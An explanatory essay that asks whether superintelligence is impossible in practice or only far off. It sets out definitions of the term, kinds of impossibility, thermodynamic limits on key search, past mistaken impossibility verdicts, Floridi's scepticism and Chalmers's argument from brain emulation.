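# Whether superintelligence is impossible in practice or only far off

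## What "superintelligence" means

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best human minds at nearly every sort of thinking, from science and strategy to persuasion and the design of machines. Some critics expect it to take a very long time. Others believe it can never exist, either because it would violate a law of mathematics or physics or because nobody could obtain the models, computing power or money required. Believers and sceptics also use the word to mean different things, so an argument that rules out one may not rule out another.

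The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), quotes this definition. Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine. But a machine could meet his definition without setting off an explosion if, for instance, each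 further step in machine design required far more resources than the last.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). "Virtually all" is weaker than Good's "all" because it allows a few gaps. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* makes the comparison more exact, setting the system against "the best human brains" in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It also leaves open what the system is made of and whether it is conscious. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour alone. The objection that a machine would only imitate understanding, which the philosopher John Searle made famous, therefore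 does not apply to superintelligence in this sense.

Definitions differ on how far a superintelligence must exceed human ability. Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, requires less. In every cognitive domain, the system must either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as possible. The second option is for games like tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player cannot beat a person who plays carefully.

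Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on that chapter of the book, shows how much the form can matter for a given task. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thinks the forms differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can do eventually, because each could lead to the others.

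Collective superintelligence is awkward to define. A reader's comment in the online discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* points out that present-day humanity is already superintelligent compared with any single person, so Bostrom must be measuring collectives against today's collectives. His earlier essay avoids the problem by excluding companies and the scientific community, although they do things that no individual can. There is also some doubt about whether a group's ability grows in proportion to its size. Another reader in the discussion estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The estimate rests on personal counts, and other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries.

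From here on, superintelligence means an artificial system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains, whichever of Bostrom's forms it takes.

### Three targets that critics run together

From here on, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. As *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes, writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and published definitions of AGI vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median person on most cognitive tasks as its reference point. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a much higher bar, defining AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence at levels that match or exceed top human ability. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes furthest, arguing that people have only some of the abilities of a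 truly general system, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. It concludes that a sudden jump past human level follows "from definitions", which is a reason to re-examine its definition of AGI.

Unbounded self-improvement, the claim that a system could keep raising its own ability without limit, is a much stronger idea than either. Chalmers sets out the arithmetic for the most dramatic version, in which machine designers need two years of work to double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and if each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level too. Chalmers does not think this would literally happen, because the known laws of physics, or even a finite supply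 of energy, would stop the process. But he thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits.

A proof that self-improvement must stop counts against superintelligence only if it also shows that the limit is too low. If a machine starts at human level and each generation is 10 per cent more able than the one before, on some agreed scale, then a process that stops for good after fifty generations ends with a machine 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117, times as able as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, ability levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow. Self-improvement is also only one route to superintelligence. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as the later book, presents the runaway process as one type of scenario and allows for a more gradual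 transition.

A machine could also be a superintelligence without being an AGI. Some authors, such as the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, include physical work in their definition of AGI. Under that definition, a machine that out-thought every living scientist but could not fold laundry would not be an AGI, but it would still be a superintelligence, because only cognitive domains count towards superintelligence. Even a good argument that robots will stay clumsy would therefore not rule out such a machine.

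This independence has a limit. If AGI covers only cognitive tasks, any system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them also matches people there. A proof that no machine could be an AGI would therefore rule out superintelligence too, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) treats the two questions as closely linked for this reason. A proof that superintelligence is impossible, however, would not rule out AGI. Chalmers's argument has separate premises for reaching human level, passing the most intelligent human and going far beyond that, and a critic could accept the first two and reject the third.

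*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. Bui also outlines what genuine machine intelligence would require, so the argument, even if it fully succeeded, would rule out only one route to AGI. The paper describes the "Singularity" as the point where AI becomes AGI, whereas Chalmers uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion, which is a different event.

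### Terms from computing

Several of the arguments use the terms "algorithm" and "Turing machine". An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output without requiring judgement. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device for carrying out algorithms, now called the Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that sets each move. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, given enough time. Turing also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

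A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance on human ratings or on problems with checkable answers.

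Researchers count the cost of training in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers, in the format that computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on ten trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a machine.)

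A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's error and its size, data or training computation. Typically the error falls as a small power of the computation. If the exponent is 0.05, using ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, a cut of about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11 per cent. Researchers fit these curves to past results, and future results could depart from them. The curves also describe average prediction error, and researchers can't directly infer from that which tasks a model will be able to do.

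### Whether "AGI" means anything without a list of tasks

Many of the definitions above refer to all, nearly all or most tasks or domains, which assumes an agreed set of them. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no such set exists, so "AGI" has no absolute meaning. In Majumdar's view, "human-level" does not help, because people differ widely and human skill is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks. "Able to solve any problem" is worse, since some problems, such as the halting problem, have no algorithmic solution.

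Majumdar replaces these phrases with a formula, AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*). An agent *A* counts as an AGI only relative to a set of tasks *T*, a mix *μ* that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance *Π*, and a budget *B* of computation, memory, practice, time and outside tools. The agent must satisfy nine conditions. The simplest is breadth, which requires the agent to reach a set score with probability at least 1 − *δ* on a task drawn at random from the mix, where *δ* is the tolerated failure rate. Other conditions require it to learn new tasks quickly, transfer experience between tasks and judge its own chances of success accurately.

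The verdict can therefore change with the mix of tasks. An agent that does well on one task and badly on another scores higher if the mix contains only the first. A one-task mix is an odd test of generality, but less contrived choices also affect the verdict. *Human ≠ AGI* mentions that averaging over all possible problems would yield the "somewhat controversial result" that the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any human.

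Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the task mix can destroy AGI status, but the proof does not support this. It adds a task at which the agent fails, and it works only if the added share is larger than *δ*. A shift in the mix can raise a system's failure rate by at most the size of the shift. If a system fails on 1 per cent of tasks and the definition tolerates 5 per cent, it therefore still meets the breadth requirement under any shift smaller than four percentage points.

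Superintelligence is a comparison, and a comparison can hold under every mix of tasks. If a machine outscores the best human on every task in *T*, it has the higher average whatever the mix. Another of Majumdar's theorems states that, for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average an agent can get across all mixes equals its score on its worst task. This applies to people as well as machines, and it doesn't settle which of them does better on that task. The word "nearly" makes the comparison depend on the mix again, because a mix consisting entirely of the exceptions could put people ahead. Anyone who claims superintelligence for a system therefore has to state the exceptions. They also have to state the budget, because beating the best mathematician in an afternoon is a different feat from doing so after a century of computation.

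The remaining result, on certification, uses Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which extends Turing's limit by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. Majumdar infers that no algorithm, including one inside the agent, can always tell from an agent's code whether it is an AGI, and that self-improvement which relies on such a certificate is "ill-posed". The inference looks doubtful when the number of tasks is finite and the budget is fixed, since a tester could then run the agent on each task until the budget ran out. Even if the inference holds, it cannot show that AGI is impossible, because the proof assumes that at least one agent satisfies the definition. Self-improvement also doesn't require a certificate. Engineers can keep a change when test scores rise, and Majumdar grants that an agent may improve on observed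 tasks.

Majumdar concludes that strong claims of AGI are undefined, rather than false, until someone names the tasks, and that the framework "does not argue against progress in artificial intelligence". The same requirement applies to sceptics. "Superintelligence will never exist" is as incomplete as "superintelligence will exist by 2040" if neither speaker names the tasks, the standard and the cost. Events could disprove a more specific claim, such as "No machine will ever outdo the best researchers at designing new medicines, on any budget that a government could raise".

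## Kinds of impossibility and how they differ from delay

The claim that no machine will do something "on any budget that a government could raise" includes an assumption about means. If governments grew a thousand times richer, the claim might be true of the old budgets and false of the new ones. "Can" and "cannot" always depend on some assumption of this kind, though speakers often leave it out.

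The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, made this dependence part of the definitions of "must" and "can". Relative to a set of premises, something must happen if the premises entail it, can happen if it is compatible with them, and cannot happen if they entail that it doesn't. The second part of the paper discusses a flaw in such definitions. Contradictory premises entail everything, so nothing is compatible with them. If a club's rules require each member to pay exactly £10 and also less than £5, then relative to the rules members can do nothing at all. When someone argues from contradictory premises that something is impossible, the conclusion follows just as trivially.

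The philosopher David Lewis (1976) gave a similar account of "can" a year earlier, in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*. He wrote that an ape can't speak Finnish but that he could, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it. Yet he couldn't work as an interpreter in Helsinki, because he had never learned the language. Both statements about Lewis are true, since only the second takes his lack of training into account. Taking more facts into account can turn a "can" into a "cannot" but never the reverse, so an impossibility claim is stronger the fewer facts it depends on.

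### Five kinds of impossibility

Something is logically impossible if definitions and the rules of logic and mathematics are enough to rule it out. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. No amount of money or technology can get round the proof. But it applies only to those tools, and a method that goes back to Archimedes can divide any angle into three if the straightedge has two marks on it.

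Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of impossibility results in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that hidden assumptions can limit a theorem in the same way. Their list includes the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. The problems people face have regularities, so one method can do better than another on them.

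Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so nobody can send a message there and get a reply within a year, whatever equipment they use. This conclusion is as certain as the law that nothing carries information faster than light.

Computational impossibility also assumes a fixed limit on how much computing people could ever do. A salesperson who must visit 30 cities and return home has about 4.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible routes. A computer that checked a billion routes per second would need 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> years to check them all, about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it can be solved in theory but the computing it requires grows too fast with its size to be feasible. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, however much computing is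 available, so it belongs with the logical impossibilities.

Epistemic impossibility arises when people cannot obtain the knowledge that a task requires. If someone seals two stones in a box, weighing the box gives their total weight but not the weight of either stone, no matter how many times it is repeated. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the general pattern, in which several different causes would produce the same data, so no amount of that data is enough to tell them apart. The limit applies only while the kind of evidence stays the same, and opening the box would remove it. (Linguists use "epistemic possibility" differently, to mean what may be true for all anyone knows.) Missing knowledge also prevents only the tasks that require it, and brewers, for example, made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast does.

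A project is economically impossible if it needs more money, materials or labour than people could gather. In 1980 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues used a particle accelerator to turn a minute quantity of bismuth into gold. Seaborg later put the cost at more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce, so nobody could supply the world's jewellers this way. A project that merely costs more than it earns is different, because any government willing to lose the money could do it. Saying that such a project cannot be done really means that nobody is willing to fund it.

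From here on, "impossible in principle" means logically or physically impossible, so that no amount of money or ingenuity would help with the task as stated. "Practically impossible" refers to computational, epistemic and economic barriers, where the laws of nature allow the task but nobody could obtain the resources or knowledge it requires. An argument can establish only practical impossibility while its author claims impossibility in principle. The philosopher William Rapaport has made this criticism of one mathematical argument about intelligence.

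### Cannot, will not and not yet

Let S(*t*) mean that a superintelligence exists at time *t*, and let M describe the means people have. The claims of impossibility and delay then have different logical forms.

| Claim | Form |
|---|---|
| Distant | There is a time *t*, far in the future, at which S(*t*) is true |
| Never | There is no time *t* at which S(*t*) is true |
| Impossible given M | M entails that there is no such time |

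If superintelligence is impossible by any means that people will ever have, it will never exist. Showing that it is impossible with the computers and methods of 2026 establishes only that people will need something else to build it.

Superintelligence could be possible and still never be built, because people might choose not to build it, ban it, or die out first. In 1958 American engineers began to design Orion, a spaceship propelled by a series of small nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the project ended in 1965. If nobody ever builds such a ship, the treaty and a lack of money will explain it better than any law of physics.

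Lewis shows how easily "won't" can turn into "can't". In his story, Tim travels back to the 1920s to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, long practice and a clear view, so by any ordinary standard he can do it. But Grandfather died in bed in 1957, and relative to that fact Tim can't. Lewis accuses fatalists of making the same switch by quietly counting the fact that something won't happen among the facts they hold fixed, which makes whatever won't happen impossible. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, then relative to a set of facts that includes this one, nobody could have built one, but a sceptic who says "impossible" presumably means more than that.

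The phrase "not yet" suggests that superintelligence will eventually arrive. "It hasn't happened so far" is neutral, so both someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible and someone who expects it in 2100 can accept it. A forecaster who is unsure can divide the probability between various dates and "never".

An impossibility is method-relative when one approach cannot reach a goal but others might. Checking all 10<sup>30</sup> routes is hopeless for the salesperson with 30 cities, but the problem can be solved another way. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that builds the best route out of shorter pieces. For each group of cities and each possible last stop, the computer keeps only the shortest path. With 30 cities this takes about 10<sup>12</sup> steps, which a computer that does a billion steps per second, with enough memory, finishes in about a quarter of an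 hour.

The claim that large language models cannot become superintelligent rules out only one approach. To conclude that superintelligence will never be built, a critic also has to show that people will find no other approach, or that every approach shares the same defect.

### The cost of trying every key

Cryptographers rely on practical impossibility and can quantify it. A modern cipher may scramble a message with a secret key of 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1, which allows 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup>, different keys.

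In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information requires at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is the Boltzmann constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Erasure reduces two possible states, 0 and 1, to one, and by the second law of thermodynamics the disorder that the memory loses must be released elsewhere as heat. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 2.85 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), which also mentions an experimental confirmation from 2012.

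Suppose, generously, that testing a key erases only one bit. The cost of testing them all is then

1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> × 2.85 × 10<sup>−21</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules.

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10<sup>34</sup> joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for nearly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. A star like the Sun shines for only about 10<sup>10</sup> years. An attacker could expect to find the key halfway through, which would halve the energy needed. Cooling the computer to 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of deep space, would cut it by another factor of about 110, but the search would still need more than 10<sup>20</sup> years of the Sun's output. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier published a thermodynamic argument of this sort in 1996, and he wrote in *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009) that a 256-bit search would take "fundamental breakthroughs in physics".

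The figure assumes that the computer erases information as it works. Ian Goldberg objected to Schneier's argument on this ground in a 2001 mailing-list post, *septillion operations per second*. A reversible computer keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it need not erase anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes such computing as the only way around Landauer's limit. Yves Lecerf in 1963 and Charles Bennett in 1973 proved that reversible Turing machines are universal, so they can compute anything an ordinary computer can. However, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* points out that circuits that approximate reversible computing are fragile, don't yet scale to large sizes and waste energy at the level of the whole system. So Landauer's limit does not rule out the search, although no existing machine could get around the limit this way.

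The figure is also based on testing each key separately. Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, needs on the order of 2<sup>128</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>256</sup>. If each step used the energy needed to erase one bit at Landauer's limit, the total would drop from 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules to about 10<sup>18</sup>, which is less than the world uses in a day. This total is only an illustration, because quantum steps are reversible, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) derives a separate minimum energy for them. But the steps must also run one after another, which would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion steps per second. Sharing the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. The search therefore remains out of reach because of the time it would take, rather than the energy.

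An attacker might not have to search through the keys at all. A newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys. Trying them all at a billion keys per second would take almost as long as the universe has existed. People solve these puzzles quickly by hand, because whatever letter replaces a common one such as E will be just as common. A 256-bit cipher could have a subtler flaw that nobody has noticed, or its owner could leave the key on a desk. The calculation shows only that irreversible, exhaustive search is hopeless, and the message is safe only if every other way of reading it is hopeless too.

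### Past verdicts of impossibility

In the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835), the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never be able "by any means" to study the chemical composition of the stars. In the terms above, he was claiming an epistemic impossibility. Chemists of his day analysed a substance by taking a sample, and nobody could fetch one from a star. Comte ruled out every method but had considered only this one. He was right that astronomers had only starlight to work with, but he underestimated how much they could learn from it. Joseph von Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the Sun's spectrum in the 1810s. In 1859 and 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen heated known elements in the laboratory, found that each has its own pattern of lines, and matched the patterns to those in sunlight.

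The astronomer Simon Newcomb was more specific about the means of flight. In *The Independent* of 22 October 1903 he asked whether flight might belong to the "great class of problems with which man can never cope". His doubts concerned a machine of steel, cloth and wire powered by electricity or steam. In the same article he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would discover forces that could carry people from continent to continent, though writers often quote only his question. Eight weeks later the Wright brothers flew a petrol-powered machine made of wood, cloth and wire.

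Newcomb had not considered the engine that eventually made powered flight work. He had also argued that larger flying machines are at a disadvantage, because doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the wing area by only four. This is correct, but it doesn't determine the size at which flight becomes impossible, and a machine carrying a person turned out to be well below that size.

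In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, made a good case against one method of getting power from atoms and extended it to all methods. *The Times* of 12 September reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". A proton that struck a nucleus could release more energy than it brought, but nuclei repel protons, which are positively charged, and so few hit that the experimenter spent far more energy than came out. This argument didn't apply to the neutron, an uncharged particle that James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which a nucleus that absorbs one neutron releases two, which strike other nuclei in turn. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium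 splits when neutrons hit it, and in December 1942 a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

The verdict against perpetual motion has lasted much better. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for machines that run without a source of energy. It argued that a force cannot produce an effect greater than its cause, an idea that physicists developed into the law of conservation of energy in the 1840s. The law applies to every machine, whatever its design, so a new kind of engine cannot overturn this verdict as one overturned Newcomb's. The academy also stopped examining attempts to trisect an angle with compass and straightedge, 62 years before Wantzel proved that it was right.

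These cases don't show how often impossibility claims are right, because people remember the famous mistakes and nobody keeps a list of the correct claims. They do suggest checking whether a claim is based on a survey of known methods, which a new method could refute, or on a constraint that all methods share, in which case the claim can be wrong only if the constraint doesn't hold.

### Floridi's "utterly implausible"

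The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, recalls a colleague who argued that people should take the Singularity seriously because flight had also once seemed impossible. Floridi rightly replied that the same reasoning would apply to immortality. Past errors show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but they don't show which current judgments of impossibility are wrong.

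Floridi thinks "true AI", which he treats as equivalent to AGI, is logically possible but "utterly implausible". He reserves "impossible" for contradictions and complains that people confuse "the Singularity will never happen" with "the Singularity is impossible". He writes that true AI is possible only in the way that a calculation longer than the life of the universe is possible, and that "it is not going to happen". He is therefore disappointed by experts who say "not yet" or "not for a long time".

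The comparison would put true AI among the practical impossibilities, next to the 256-bit search. A cryptographer can estimate the difficulty of that search by multiplying the number of keys by the resources each test needs, but Floridi offers no such estimate for true AI. His reasons are that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it, that scientists understand very little about the brain, and that nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent being could emerge from a Turing machine. All of this could be true whether true AI is impossible or people just haven't worked it out yet. For example, nobody knew how to get useful power from atoms when Rutherford gave his speech.

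His other comparisons suggest something weaker. He likens belief in the Singularity to belief in Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to find. The teapot is improbable because nobody has any reason to think it is there, but a space agency could easily put one there. Floridi also qualifies his verdict with "to the best of our knowledge", and he would reconsider if someone found evidence in "current and foreseeable" computer science. With those qualifications, his claim is a judgement of low probability based on the evidence of 2022. Nothing in the article supports the stronger reading, that true AI is practically impossible.

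He also argues against "not yet" by writing that if machines like the Terminator were merely a long way off, "we should panic. Immediately." Even if that were true, it would be a reason to hope that "not yet" is false, not evidence that it is. It also isn't obvious that a distant danger calls for panic, since we would have time to prepare.

Floridi's critics have sometimes argued no better than he has. An article in The Next Web (2016), replying to an earlier statement of his view, objected that an event can still happen even if it hasn't happened yet. This is true, but Floridi accepts that true AI is logically possible. The article also appealed to the "unrelenting logic" of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi answers that exponential growth often levels off, and quotes a joke from *The Economist* that turkeys, if they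 kept growing at their recent rate, would dwarf the planet within 6,000 years. Neither argument establishes how much computation true AI would need.

One piece of Floridi's evidence is out of date. He treats the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, as a very low bar that true AI would have to clear, and in 2022 he wrote that no program had ever cleared it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked GPT-4.5, a language model told to play a human character, as the person 73 per cent of the time. This does not refute Floridi, because he considers the test necessary but not sufficient, but he can no longer cite the machines' failure to pass it.

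Much of Floridi's case also concerns whether machines have intelligence or understanding, rather than how well they perform. He holds that computers act successfully with no intelligence, and he expects them to do more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability. If outperforming people counts as thinking, he writes, the disagreement is "a linguistic debate". A machine could therefore exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain, and so be a superintelligence as defined by performance, and Floridi could still deny that it understood anything.

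Floridi does make one claim that bears on performance. He argues that machines succeed largely because people have "enveloped" the world in sensors, data and software, making it easy for machines to work in. If machines always needed this help, they might do badly wherever people had not provided it, and would lack the breadth that superintelligence requires. But he gives no reason to think that this preparation must stop before it covers most intellectual work, and much of science, law and programming already takes place in text and data that computers can read.

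## Whether superintelligence is possible in principle

Floridi grants that true AI is logically possible, but so is a perpetual motion machine, which only the laws of physics rule out. To argue that those laws allow superintelligence, its defenders usually begin with the human brain, a physical object that already produces intelligence. Chalmers set out the most careful version of the case in 2010. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

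1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and he adds "absent defeaters" to all three. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The argument therefore concerns what people and machines are able to create, even if they never create it.

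Chalmers also counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, though he admits that there is no sharp line between a shortage that stops people from using an ability and one that means they never had it. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument that superintelligence is possible in principle and still think it is impossible in practice, because it would need more resources than the world could ever supply.

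The premises rest on smaller steps, and each kind of sceptic has to reject a different one.

| Step | Who has to reject it |
|---|---|
| The brain produces intelligence by physical processes alone | Dualists who think that a non-physical mind steers the brain |
| A computer could reproduce what those processes do | Anyone who thinks that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate |
| People could obtain the program and run it | Critics who think that the brain is too complex to model, or the computation too expensive |
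| Something more able than the ablest person can exist, and people could build it | Critics who think that people are already near the top |
| The gains add up to a large gap | Critics who expect each gain to be smaller than the last |

### The brain as an existence proof

Chalmers gives two arguments for his first premise. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its general patterns of behaviour, so the emulation would behave about as intelligently as a person. The other argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

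Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a billion billion, anyone wondering how hard it is for intelligence to evolve would still live on such a planet, so they could infer little about the odds from the fact that it evolved there. Octopuses provide some independent evidence, because their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago and their problem-solving abilities evolved separately. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers accepted that these doubts were serious enough for him to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

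The existence of human brains proves that the laws of nature allow human-level intelligence, however unlikely those brains were to arise. But it proves this only for living tissue that grows over many years. Nobody has observed a mind that exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, so the claim that superintelligence is possible needs further argument.

Some critics doubt that emulating a brain would be enough. Francis Heylighen emphasised the body and Chris Nunn emphasised culture, both of which they feared an artificial system would lack. Chalmers replied that engineers could also simulate a body and its surroundings, or put the system in a robot, though this would take more resources. Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers estimates that it could take until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another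 century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for bodies and environments. He offers these figures as reasonable guesses and doesn't claim they are scientific.

Dualism would make the argument fail at its first step. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for non-physical processes that both affect behaviour and are impossible to emulate. He still doesn't regard the matter as "entirely settled".

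Searle's objection that machines only imitate understanding rests on his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who understands no Chinese but answers written questions in it by following a rule book. Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument sets no limit on how well a machine can perform.

### What the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle adds

Even if the brain is entirely physical, it doesn't follow that a computer could do what it does. The Church-Turing thesis, which is generally accepted, is that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. It doesn't cover all physical processes, and the brain might depend on some that no algorithm can reproduce exactly.

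In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed a physical principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other computer, given the right program. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the original, even statistically. The computer must also work "by finite means", so that only a finite part of it moves at each step, according to a rule that someone could write down in full. Quanta Magazine (2015) illustrates the thinking behind the principle with a person multiplying on an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator, which look nothing alike but are governed by the same laws of physics.

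The principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system fails for Turing machines in classical physics. The physicist Michael Nielsen warns that it looks "deceptively obvious". A classical pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range. There are more such angles than finite inputs to a Turing machine, so most angles have no exact description that the machine could read, and it can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists know, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It still cannot compute any function that a Turing machine cannot, so it cannot solve the halting problem.

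Deutsch treats the principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. Logic does not rule out a physical device that correctly reports whether any given program will stop. If a well-tested theory of physics implied that such a device could exist, physicists would have to give up the principle.

The brain is a physical system, so if the principle is true, some program would behave just as a given brain does, and living cells are not essential to that behavior. But the principle doesn't identify the program or limit how long it takes to run. A computer that needed a billion years to simulate one second of thought would satisfy it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the simulation argument because they think nobody could ever obtain an adequate mathematical model of the brain. The principle alone does not refute this objection, because a program can exist mathematically even if nobody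 can find it.

The case for superintelligence also doesn't require perfect simulation. Small errors in an emulated brain would grow, and the emulation would soon make different choices from the original. Simulated weather similarly stops matching the real weather after a few weeks, but it still has realistic storms and cold fronts. An emulation of Einstein could likewise be as good at physics as Einstein without having the same thoughts at the same times.

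Superintelligence could still be possible even if the brain depends on something that no computer can simulate. Chalmers points out that his argument does not require the artificial system to be a computer. If the brain evolved to use some exotic process, engineers might learn to use it in a device. They might also fail, but a critic would need a separate argument to show that they would.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence, because a system limited to what Turing machines can compute could never create one that exceeds that limit. Chalmers replied that superintelligence needn't exceed it. If people can't compute anything that Turing machines can't, neither can mice, so the whole range of intelligence from mouse to Einstein falls within the limit. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein is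 near the highest intelligence possible within it.

### From human level to far above it

Chalmers's second premise depends on building AI by a method that people can improve. Parents cannot get more intelligent children by reproducing more skilfully, and a more accurate emulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Engineers can improve machine learning, however, by changing the learning algorithm or extending the training. Chalmers expects that if emulation came first, fast emulated researchers would help find a method that can be improved.

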